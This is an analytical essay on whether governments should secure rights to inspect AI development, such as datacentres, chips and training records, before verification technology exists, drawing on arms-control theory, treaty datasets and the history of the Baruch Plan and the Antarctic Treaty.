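# Securing the right to inspect AI development before the verification technology exists

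## The right to inspect AI development and the argument for securing it early

Inspection of AI development means giving outsiders access to the sites, records and equipment that companies and states use to build AI systems. Some of these sites are among the most closely guarded places in the economy. The case for inspection comes from arms control, where a rule between rivals is worth little if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. One argument is that governments should agree to admit inspectors soon, before engineers have finished the devices that would make inspection precise and discreet, because governments will refuse more firmly once AI matters more to their armies and industries.

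Verification means checking whether a party keeps to a rule it has accepted, through any mix of declarations, monitoring and inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explains the need for it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each does worst by holding back alone. Restraint can survive there if the parties keep dealing with each other and each can see when the other cheats. A state that cannot detect cheating has little reason to bind itself. Distrust makes verification more necessary, but it need not rule out a deal. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* gives the example of American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah.

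### What inspectors would look at

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research names three things a government would want to know about a rival: where its AI chips are, how it uses them, and what the resulting systems can do. Chips come first because they are physical objects. Anyone can copy code and data, but only a few companies make the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. (The usual word for these chips, and for the work done on them, is "compute".)

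Finding the chips is the simplest task. Inspectors could visit a datacentre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start this immediately if they had access. On-chip reporting could replace some of the visits. It uses functions in or beside a chip to report the chip's location or activity to an outside party. For instance, a chip might answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its reply would limit how far away it could be.

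Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing from its location alone, so they would want the datacentre's records of which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. They might compare these records with readings of power use or of traffic between chips. They might also rerun part of a declared training run to check whether it produces the result the developer reported. They could also interview staff, or give them a protected way to report violations. Testing a released chatbot cannot replace these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that such testing reveals nothing about systems that a developer keeps to itself.

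Inspectors must check the declared work and also confirm that the known datacentres did nothing else and that no hidden ones exist. So even a narrow rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, requires them to look at a lot of innocent activity. Baker and colleagues would limit these checks to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which excludes small users but covers every leading developer.

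Governments can learn something about AI development without anyone's permission by using their own satellites and other remote sensors, known in arms control as "national technical means". The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large datacentres are. But satellites can show a building and its power supply, not the computation inside, and Harack and colleagues conclude that such unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules about what the chips do.

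Someone has to open the door, then, and whoever opens it gives something away. The exposure cost of an inspection is what the host loses because inspectors also learn military or commercial secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who wanted only to know whether one training run stayed below a limit could find out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, and where the bottlenecks are. (Scholars of arms control give this leakage as a reason why agreements are so rare.)

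How much secret information an inspection exposes depends on its terms. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) distinguish inspection regimes by, among other things, depth of access, who does the inspecting, and whether visits happen automatically or only on request. A challenge inspection, in which another party names a suspected site, declared or not, and inspectors go there, is about the most intrusive kind. Managed access makes inspections less intrusive by letting the host conceal unrelated secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed a similar approach for military drones, with inspectors reading only the software that could command a forbidden function. Verification technology is meant to limit what inspectors see by technical means, such as tamper-evident chips or cryptographic proofs that let them check a claim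 about computing work while seeing little else.

### Three things that "legitimacy" can mean

An inspection right is legitimate, roughly, when people generally accept that outsiders may look. That acceptance can be legal, where a treaty or statute permits inspection; political, where leaders say they will let inspectors in; or a matter of habit, where inspectors come and nobody protests or gets in their way. Nuclear history has examples of each without the others, so they are not necessarily stages of one process.

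An inspection agency can have a legal power without being in the habit of using it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, a system of declarations, material accounting and inspection for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that until 1991 the agency had powers it was not using, including the power to take environmental samples. It began to use them after the discovery that Iraq had come close to a bomb while under inspection. Legal powers can also lack political backing. Under the IAEA's older agreements, inspectors could in principle investigate a suspect site, but the political bar was much higher than under the later agreements, and they investigated such sites far less often.

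By early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Both governments had accepted that some foreign inspectors would come, but they never agreed on the terms. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, and no legal right to inspect or actual inspections came of the concession.

States already follow parts of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, although it has never entered into force. Nobody can invoke its on-site inspections until it does, but states host its network of some 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. According to Baker, the signatories have also kept to the ban on testing.

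On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). This shows some political acceptance, but it gives no inspector the right to enter a building, and supporting the development of these tools is far from agreeing to let Chinese officials use them in California.

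### The timing argument

Set out in full, the argument for securing inspection early rests on four premises:

1. Acceptance of inspection takes years to win.
2. Resistance to it grows as the technology gains military and commercial value.
3. Acceptance won early lasts.
4. States can agree to a right of inspection before the tools for using it exist.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction, and Baker comes closest to stating it. Baker's study, done mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, recommends building an incomplete verification system first, with "authorities and precedents" that would let states close its gaps quickly once the political will appears. Baker therefore wants both a treaty clause authorizing inspections and an established practice of inspectors visiting sites. But Baker does not argue that resistance will grow. If anything, the study suggests that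 states may become more willing to accept the burdens of verification as the security risks of AI become more pressing.

**Acceptance of inspections takes years.** Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the IAEA agreed its model for comprehensive inspections thirteen years after its founding, and expects AI institutions to need years or decades as well. According to an agency history that Baker quotes, governments in the early days would have regarded short-notice inspections, now an important part of the system, as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". These dates alone are weak evidence, though, because a slow negotiation may only mean that nobody was in a hurry. Stronger evidence would come from cases where governments wanted a deal and had workable methods, but still needed years to persuade their soldiers, officials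 and firms. Quick consent after a shock would be evidence against the premise. Baker and colleagues think shocks can have this effect, and cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that brought deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

**Resistance to inspection grows with the technology's value.** Daley gives a reason to believe this. Two states that both fear surprise may agree to monitor each other, but a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead would weaken that lead by giving warning. But in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher, though both weapons were mature by then. Testing the premise would require comparing the same government's answers to the same kind of request before and after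 the technology's value became clear, and looking at the reasons its officials gave. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because leaders and relations between states change over the same years.

The premise that **early acceptance lasts** seems to me the weakest in the argument. Whatever would make states refuse inspectors later would also give them a reason to expel those they had already admitted, so the premise holds only if something keeps states to their word.

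Belfield suggests that institutions, once they exist, create their own pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. IAEA safeguards grew in this way, from covering research reactors to covering every declared facility in a state and then, in many states, undeclared ones.

Terms agreed early can also stay in force after they prove inadequate, as the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements show. Their negotiators did not design them to find secret facilities, partly because they thought far-reaching access was politically unacceptable. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built such facilities while under these agreements. The remedy had to be ratified state by state and still covers fewer countries than the original agreements. AI could outgrow its rules much sooner. AMC Insights (2026) notes that the 1997 procedures for inspecting chemical plants largely hold up because chemical weapons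 have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities move on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The argument for securing inspection rights early assumes that those rights will last. Rights that survived a change of government, a crisis and a change in the technology itself would support that premise. Withdrawal as soon as the stakes rose would refute it, and a right that formally survived while the dangerous work moved outside its scope would do nearly as much damage to it.

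Past agreements give mixed support to the premise that the right to inspect can come before the tools. The IAEA's unused powers support it, as does the rule that let members approve new inspection technologies by majority vote, without reopening the agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence against it. Harack and colleagues say that states agreed to the convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of checking compliance, and it still has no standing inspection system. A rule can therefore come before verification, but verification may then never arrive. The best support for the premise would be an agreement that granted access in general terms and left the methods for later, and whose hosts were still willing to be inspected once the methods existed.

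The argument depends on all four premises. Securing consent early gains little if fear can make governments consent quickly later, or if they can withdraw early consent at will.

### Technology first, or political will first

Many specialists would develop verification tools before seeking the right to inspect. They reason that governments refuse inspection because of what it would expose, so a device that reveals less makes consent easier at any given level of distrust. Harack and colleagues point to the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals that leaders could consider. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) later contrasts human inspectors, who remember whatever they see, with code that both sides can read in advance and that passes on only the agreed result. Baker and colleagues call for research, pilot programmes and adversarial testing now, so that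 governments have proven methods to choose from when they negotiate. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* takes a similar position, though Amodo is a hardware firm that builds such equipment and so has an interest in the conclusion.

Daley doubts that better monitoring instruments always help. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data, including data collected years earlier. A host that fears this will restrict what it hands over, and the other side will then ask for more. Better instruments may therefore make agreement harder. Harack and colleagues do not claim that tools suffice, and they say AI computations will stay largely unverifiable without political will.

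The opposing view is that the main obstacle is a lack of political will and that crude methods are good enough. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. AI Frontiers goes further and proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, where they could read internal logs, messages and code. It responds to concerns about secrecy by claiming that secrets already leak through espionage and staff who change jobs. As a precedent, it cites the Russian and American inspectors who counted warheads by hand at each other's bases.

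Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will at the outset, so their work cannot show where it would come from. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research. AI Frontiers suggests fear as a source of political will, expecting that mass unemployment or new weapons could quickly make both governments want a slowdown. If so, the argument for securing the right early is much weaker, because governments would be most willing to allow inspection of the technology when it was most valuable.

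These positions can be partly combined. Baker asks for both secrecy-preserving methods and an early, partial inspection system. Belfield also favours starting early, but with domestic rules and shared testing, and leaves trial inspections of datacentres to the last of five phases in building an international agency. Daley wants rivals to test instruments together "before treaty positions harden", and cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing concepts later used in the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. The group began long before governments agreed on the ban, but it worked within an existing arms-control system, and Daley does not think there are twenty years to do the same for AI.

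## Why states refuse inspectors

A state that keeps every rule it has accepted may still have good reason to refuse inspectors, because an inspector who can see that a base contains no banned missiles may also see how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this problem to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and bargaining could often produce the same outcome. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always dispel that fear by opening its territory.

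A deal therefore needs monitoring that is close enough to probably catch a cheater, but not so revealing that the monitoring side would rather attack or out-arm the host than keep the deal. When reassuring the other side takes more openness than the host can safely give, the two sides can't reach a deal, even if both would gain from restraint.

### The bargaining model

Coe and Vaynman set this out as a game between a state that may arm and a rival that watches it. In each round the rival either offers to settle their disputes on some terms or takes a costly step such as counter-arming, sanctions or war. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, answers the offer, and may then invest in arms. If it stays closed to monitors, a deal is possible only when

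δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of investment produces the weapon, W is what the state can expect once it has the weapon, V is what it can expect under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. On the left, S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race. A cheater forfeits it if the weapon succeeds, since a finished weapon soon becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the rival notices, which happens with probability τ. (δ discounts payoffs that arrive a round later.)

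Admitting inspectors raises τ, which helps, but it may also improve the rival's prospects in a war. The host can respond by expelling the inspectors and then arming openly. Expulsion brings immediate punishment, whereas secret cheating might go unnoticed for a while, but expulsion also stops the rival from striking while inspectors have access. An inspection deal survives only if it is worth more to the two sides together than these alternatives.

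If inspection revealed only violations, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the cheating, because inspectors could watch more closely. So a technology's growing value does not by itself make inspection impossible, but it does make closer inspection necessary, and the host then has to worry about everything else the inspectors see.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing this danger. American officials mostly took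 the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. They reached no such deal on armies or air forces, whose men and factories could switch quickly from civilian work. France wanted inspectors, but Britain refused because they would have discovered how poorly supplied it was. The Admiralty said that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

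In Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. In further talks from 1985 to 1987, it devised a sensor for a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Because both the technology and the politics changed, it is unclear whether either change alone would have been enough to make inspections acceptable.

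The Soviet reassessment also shows that the evidence is hard to interpret, because Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off largely by what officials believed, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always cite secrecy as their reason. Soviet internal records are also less extensive than Western ones. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures how much was at stake, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

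### An illustration with made-up numbers

A much simpler calculation shows how a deal can disappear and return. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so inspectors deter it when p is at least G/(G + L). With G = 30 and L = 50, they need a detection probability of 0.375. Assume this probability equals the intrusiveness of the inspections, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the host tolerates up to 0.6. Any level of intrusiveness from 0.375 to 0.6 then suits both sides.

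Some years later the technology is worth more. G has risen to 150, and the host, with more secrets to protect, tolerates only 0.4. Inspectors now need 0.75, so no deal exists. The larger G does most of the damage, since 0.75 exceeds even the old tolerance. Now suppose engineers produce a tool that halves exposure for each unit of detection. The host can accept detection of up to 0.8, and a deal is possible again. (A heavier penalty would also work: with L at 225, detection of 0.4 is enough.)

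Both schools can use this example to support their view. Someone who believes the timing argument would sign at the start, while there was room for a deal, and someone who puts technology first would build the tool and sign later. But if inspections under an early agreement still catch cheating with probability 0.6 after G reaches 150, cheating is worth 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, so the old terms no longer deter it. Deterring it would require closer inspections at a time when the host wants inspectors to see less.

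A host will tolerate inspections only if it would lose more by leaving the treaty than by staying. Early consent may help by making a later refusal more conspicuous. Rivals learn little when a government that has never admitted inspectors continues to keep them out, but in Coe and Vaynman's model they respond immediately when a government expels them. Whether the threat of that response deters the host depends on what its rivals can do and what it would lose with the treaty, and signing alone adds little to either.

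### Technologies in the "dead zone"

The range of inspection deals that states would accept also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

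| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use looks like civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, e.g. long-range missiles after 1970 | Intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities, e.g. nuclear material |
| **Many uses** | Monitoring from outside or restricted visits, e.g. warships and aircraft | "Dead zone", e.g. cyber weapons and recent drones |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this scheme on 24 weapon technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed category. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only biological weapons produced an agreement, which has no verification protocol. They graded the history as strongly supporting the theory in 23 episodes, moderately supporting it in one, and neutral in five. However, they assigned both the properties and the grades themselves, and "high" and "low" ratings leave a good deal to judgment.

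Waiting helped resolve a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over missile inspections. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space-launch sites, which then looked alike. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched larger, visibly different rockets into space, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with this change. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets had become easier to recognise, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished missiles from space rockets by their designs and launch facilities.

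Delay made it harder to agree on arms control in space. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for, so in 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without providing for verification. Ten years later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose enough to create "an unacceptable risk". This is good evidence that the chance for agreement can disappear as a technology spreads, although the 1967 treaty secured an early limit on weapons rather than a right to inspect.

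Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, and no government will want to reveal code it uses everywhere to a rival. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, though they admit that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. But AI is not among the 24 technologies they tested, and their selection rules exclude components such as microprocessors, which many proposals for AI inspection would count.

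Coe and Vaynman's pessimism also applies best to a rule that restricts only military AI. If a rule capped every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would not need to distinguish military models from civilian ones. They consider a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, a ban on all mechanised vehicles, which would have been easier to check but would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. A general cap on AI would likewise restrict civilian uses, and inspectors would still be entering datacentres that hold other people's secrets.

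### Whether refusal hardens

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can change its course easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. The case for securing inspection rights early relies on this later difficulty, but the early lack of knowledge is a problem for it, because negotiators may not yet know what inspectors should look for. They could agree on a broad right of access and settle the details later, but a government may refuse an open-ended right because it cannot easily estimate what inspections would expose.

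The most convincing explanation for why refusal grows is that as a technology spreads, more secrets end up beside whatever inspectors came to see, as satellites show. People also acquire an interest in keeping inspectors out. Chemical companies, for instance, pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. Daley argues that a state also has reason to refuse if it expects to lead.

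Constitutional theory offers a related argument for acting early. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people who cannot predict how a lasting rule will affect them tend to prefer one they could accept in any position. Before anyone knows who will lead in a technology, each government can imagine being a worried rival who wants inspections as easily as being the leader who must accept them. Later, the leader has secrets to protect, and a government that has fallen behind may want to hide its weakness, as Britain did between the wars.

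Uncertainty can also push governments the other way, into racing ahead in case a rival makes a breakthrough. Treaty designers can reassure them with clauses that allow revision or withdrawal. Easy withdrawal makes early consent less risky, but it also lets governments leave later with few consequences.

States' resistance to inspectors can also weaken over time. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, conclude that the most durable inspection regimes arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. That fear tends to develop once a technology is powerful, rather than while it is new. Parity may also make states more willing to accept inspection. Vaynman and Volpe remark that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. Governments may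 also learn that being inspected has benefits. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so make an attack less likely.

I think the argument that resistance to inspection hardens over time is stronger for exposure than for willingness in general. A technology almost certainly becomes more awkward to inspect as it spreads through the economy. Whether governments become less willing to allow inspection depends on how frightened they are in the meantime, and neither theory settles that.

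### The Alva Myrdal Centre's treaty data

Past treaties offer a rough check. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms-control agreements since 1817. The centre, part of Uppsala University in Sweden, first released the database in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI.

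Wan, Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the 128 agreements they studied have no oversight. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They want states to act on military AI before armed forces depend on it too heavily to accept limits. But their figures fit a political explanation at least as well as one based on military dependence, since many of the weapons that states opened to inspection around the end of the Cold War had existed for decades.

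*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, estimates how demanding verification is in 31 agreements. It scores them from 0 to 100 on depth of access, inspectors' independence, whether inspections start automatically, the number of verification mechanisms, provisions for national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover.

On this scale, the number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, automatic triggers and phase coverage each have 1.5, and the remaining two factors have less. Treaties on high-risk weapons score an average of 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones.

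Verification seems to rise with danger, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.82, while Open Skies, a treaty on observation flights, scores 36.47, above the high-risk average. The three highest scores are for START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.74), all between Washington and Moscow. *Trust but Quantify* attributes these scores to political symmetry, since each side could demand of the other what it accepted itself. That explanation fits these three treaties well, but not the fourth-ranked Iran nuclear deal (48.82), under which only Iran had to open its nuclear programme.

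The paper sets its own weights, and its online tool lets users change them. More seriously, the score can fail to reflect how far an inspection right reaches. The Antarctic Treaty scores just 17.35 although it lets its parties inspect any station at any time, probably because one sweeping right counts as few mechanisms. This flaw matters for the timing argument because its supporters want exactly this kind of right.

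The data are clearer about who does the inspecting. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms and found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases in bilateral treaties. In multilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty inspects in 26%, and an existing outside body inspects in 21%. These institutions run about a fifth of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. They tend to have access to wider areas, whereas states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states do. The two papers count different numbers of treaties for the same 99 mechanisms, 31 in the first and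 33 in the second, which is a small sign that the teams worked quickly.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the trade-off by telling the rival only whether the host has complied. Institutions play a prominent role in challenge inspections, which fits that idea. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and the CIA still infiltrated them.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García et al., 2026) found no significant link between a treaty's verification demands and states' failure to ratify it. If anything, treaties with more verification mechanisms had slightly fewer states that signed but did not ratify. This seems to contradict the theory that states refuse inspectors because of what inspections would expose. However, governments unwilling to accept inspection would probably have refused to sign or weakened the text beforehand, and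 a database of finished agreements does not record inspections rejected during negotiations.

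## Early bids for inspection: atomic energy, Antarctica and nuclear tests, 1946–1963

Between 1946 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over foreign inspectors in talks on atomic energy as a whole, Antarctica, and a ban on nuclear tests. Inspectors went only to Antarctica.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments accepted the principle of inspecting atomic energy within six months of the bombing of Hiroshima. On 24 January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote and asked it for "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means". The Soviet Union had approved the wording a month earlier. A 1972 study for the US Congress, available on govinfo, describes the subsequent argument over what that phrase should mean in practice.

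The first American planners distrusted inspection. In March 1946 a board of consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They pointed out that uranium goes through much the same stages whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors checking a national programme would have to follow the material through every stage and then judge what its owners meant to do with it. That would take a large staff who understood a fast-changing science, and good scientists would not want to be policemen. The consultants also thought that so many foreign inspectors would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

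The consultants proposed that an international authority do the dangerous work itself, from mining uranium to running the reactors that made plutonium. Any national plant of the same kind would then break the rules by existing, so nobody would have to prove what it was for. Countries could keep research reactors and power stations that used "denatured" fuel, contaminated so that it would not explode. This relied on unproven technology, which other scientists soon criticised, and denaturing of the kind the consultants hoped for turned out not to be possible.

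Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed partly to reassure Congress, presented the official American version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. His plan left more of the mining in national or private hands, so it relied more on licensing and inspection, and he insisted that the authority's staff have free entry and exit. He also added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

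Under this plan the authority would first survey raw materials, including the Soviet Union's. It would then take over facilities and receive secrets in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. American negotiators never said when that would be, or when they would stop making new bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned about Soviet resources in the first stage and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Inspectors might also have found targets for a preventive attack.

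Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first, with existing ones destroyed within three months, and a committee to work out methods of control. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone had agreed how to check on the others.

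On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on it and sent it back. To make inspection easier to accept, a second report in September 1947 included 21 proposals on the rights of inspectors and the limits on those rights, including a requirement for warrants or special consent in some cases. The Soviet Union offered "periodic inspections" of declared facilities but refused to have inspectors stationed permanently on its soil, and it proposed almost nothing on hidden facilities. American officials thought the Soviet offer amounted to little more than checking records.

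The Commission's third report, in May 1948, declared an impasse. On 22 June, the Security Council voted nine to two for a resolution approving all three reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to the Office of the Historian's *501.BC Atomic/6–1148*, a diplomatic file with editors' notes. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn, to no effect. It suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

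### Inspection, sequence or veto?

The veto was probably the least important issue, though it got the most attention. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official who wrote a history of the negotiations, thought that Baruch's stand on the veto had let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". He also thought the Americans should have explored a 1947 Soviet proposal to let the control body decide some matters by majority vote.

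Bechhoefer thought the deepest disagreement was over the order in which the ban on weapons and the system of control should take effect. The Soviet Union later offered to introduce both simultaneously, according to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. The two sides still did not agree, so the order cannot have been the only obstacle.

In a June 1946 telegram, *501.BC Atomic/6–2646*, Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called inspection the "basic issue" and accused Gromyko of obscuring it. Soviet documents published much later complicate this account. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes how the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled Stalin on 7 November 1946 to suggest calling for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", because the Americans were benefiting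 from Soviet silence on the subject. Stalin approved two days later. But he had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945, and Holloway doubts that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also emphasises that Stalin was unwilling to limit Soviet sovereignty when he was close to having a bomb.

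Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", and if they are right, no rearrangement of its terms would have saved it. They doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their survival, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. American support for the plan was also weaker than it looked. The US army had shrunk by millions of men, and the bomb made up for Soviet superiority on the ground. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant correctly said three or four. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to make concessions in 1946.

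The congressional study puts more of the blame on American planning. It finds that the planners hardly considered what the Soviet Union could accept, and raises the possibility that recognising a Soviet sphere of influence in Eastern Europe might have gained inspectors some access. That possibility is hard to reconcile with Stalin's bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have needed a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 or the two countries were equally strong.

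The inspection and sequence explanations seem to me to be the same. Soviet leaders might have accepted some inspectors after the United States disarmed, or some delay in disarmament if there were no inspectors, but Baruch's plan would have let foreigners map Soviet industry while the United States kept its bombs. Stalin could approve the phrase because he did not expect to have to admit any inspectors, so the cables also show that a leader's endorsement of inspection may mean little.

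Zaidi and Dafoe studied this history for lessons about powerful new technologies, including AI. They conclude that a major shock can turn a radical proposal into official policy, but that much of the support for it may be shallow or cynical. In their account, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda by mid-1946. Secrecy also led to bad policy. An American war plan of January 1946, for example, assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. Scientists gave the proposals their detail and much of their public appeal, but opponents could dismiss the scientists as politically naive.

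They list many reasons to be careful with the comparison. States controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI, which is already in use across the economy. Nuclear activity is also easier to verify. This is also a single case, and the records are far better on the American side. The timing argument has a further problem. Atomic energy was a young technology at the time of the Baruch Plan, but everyone had already seen what it could do to a city. The plan is therefore better evidence of whether governments will accept inspection soon after a weapon appears than of whether they would have accepted it before anyone knew the weapon's value.

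The consultants' preference for ownership did not outlast the plan either. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, notes that governments later settled on national programmes under IAEA inspection because they thought an imperfect system was better than none, although the planners of the 1940s had emphatically rejected that arrangement as too weak.

### Antarctica

In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Article VII gives inspectors "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". They may inspect all stations, installations and equipment there, as well as ships and aircraft at their loading and unloading points. Governments entitled to send inspectors may also observe any part of the continent from the air. The Soviet Union accepted these terms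 even though it had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the two countries photograph each other's territory from the air.

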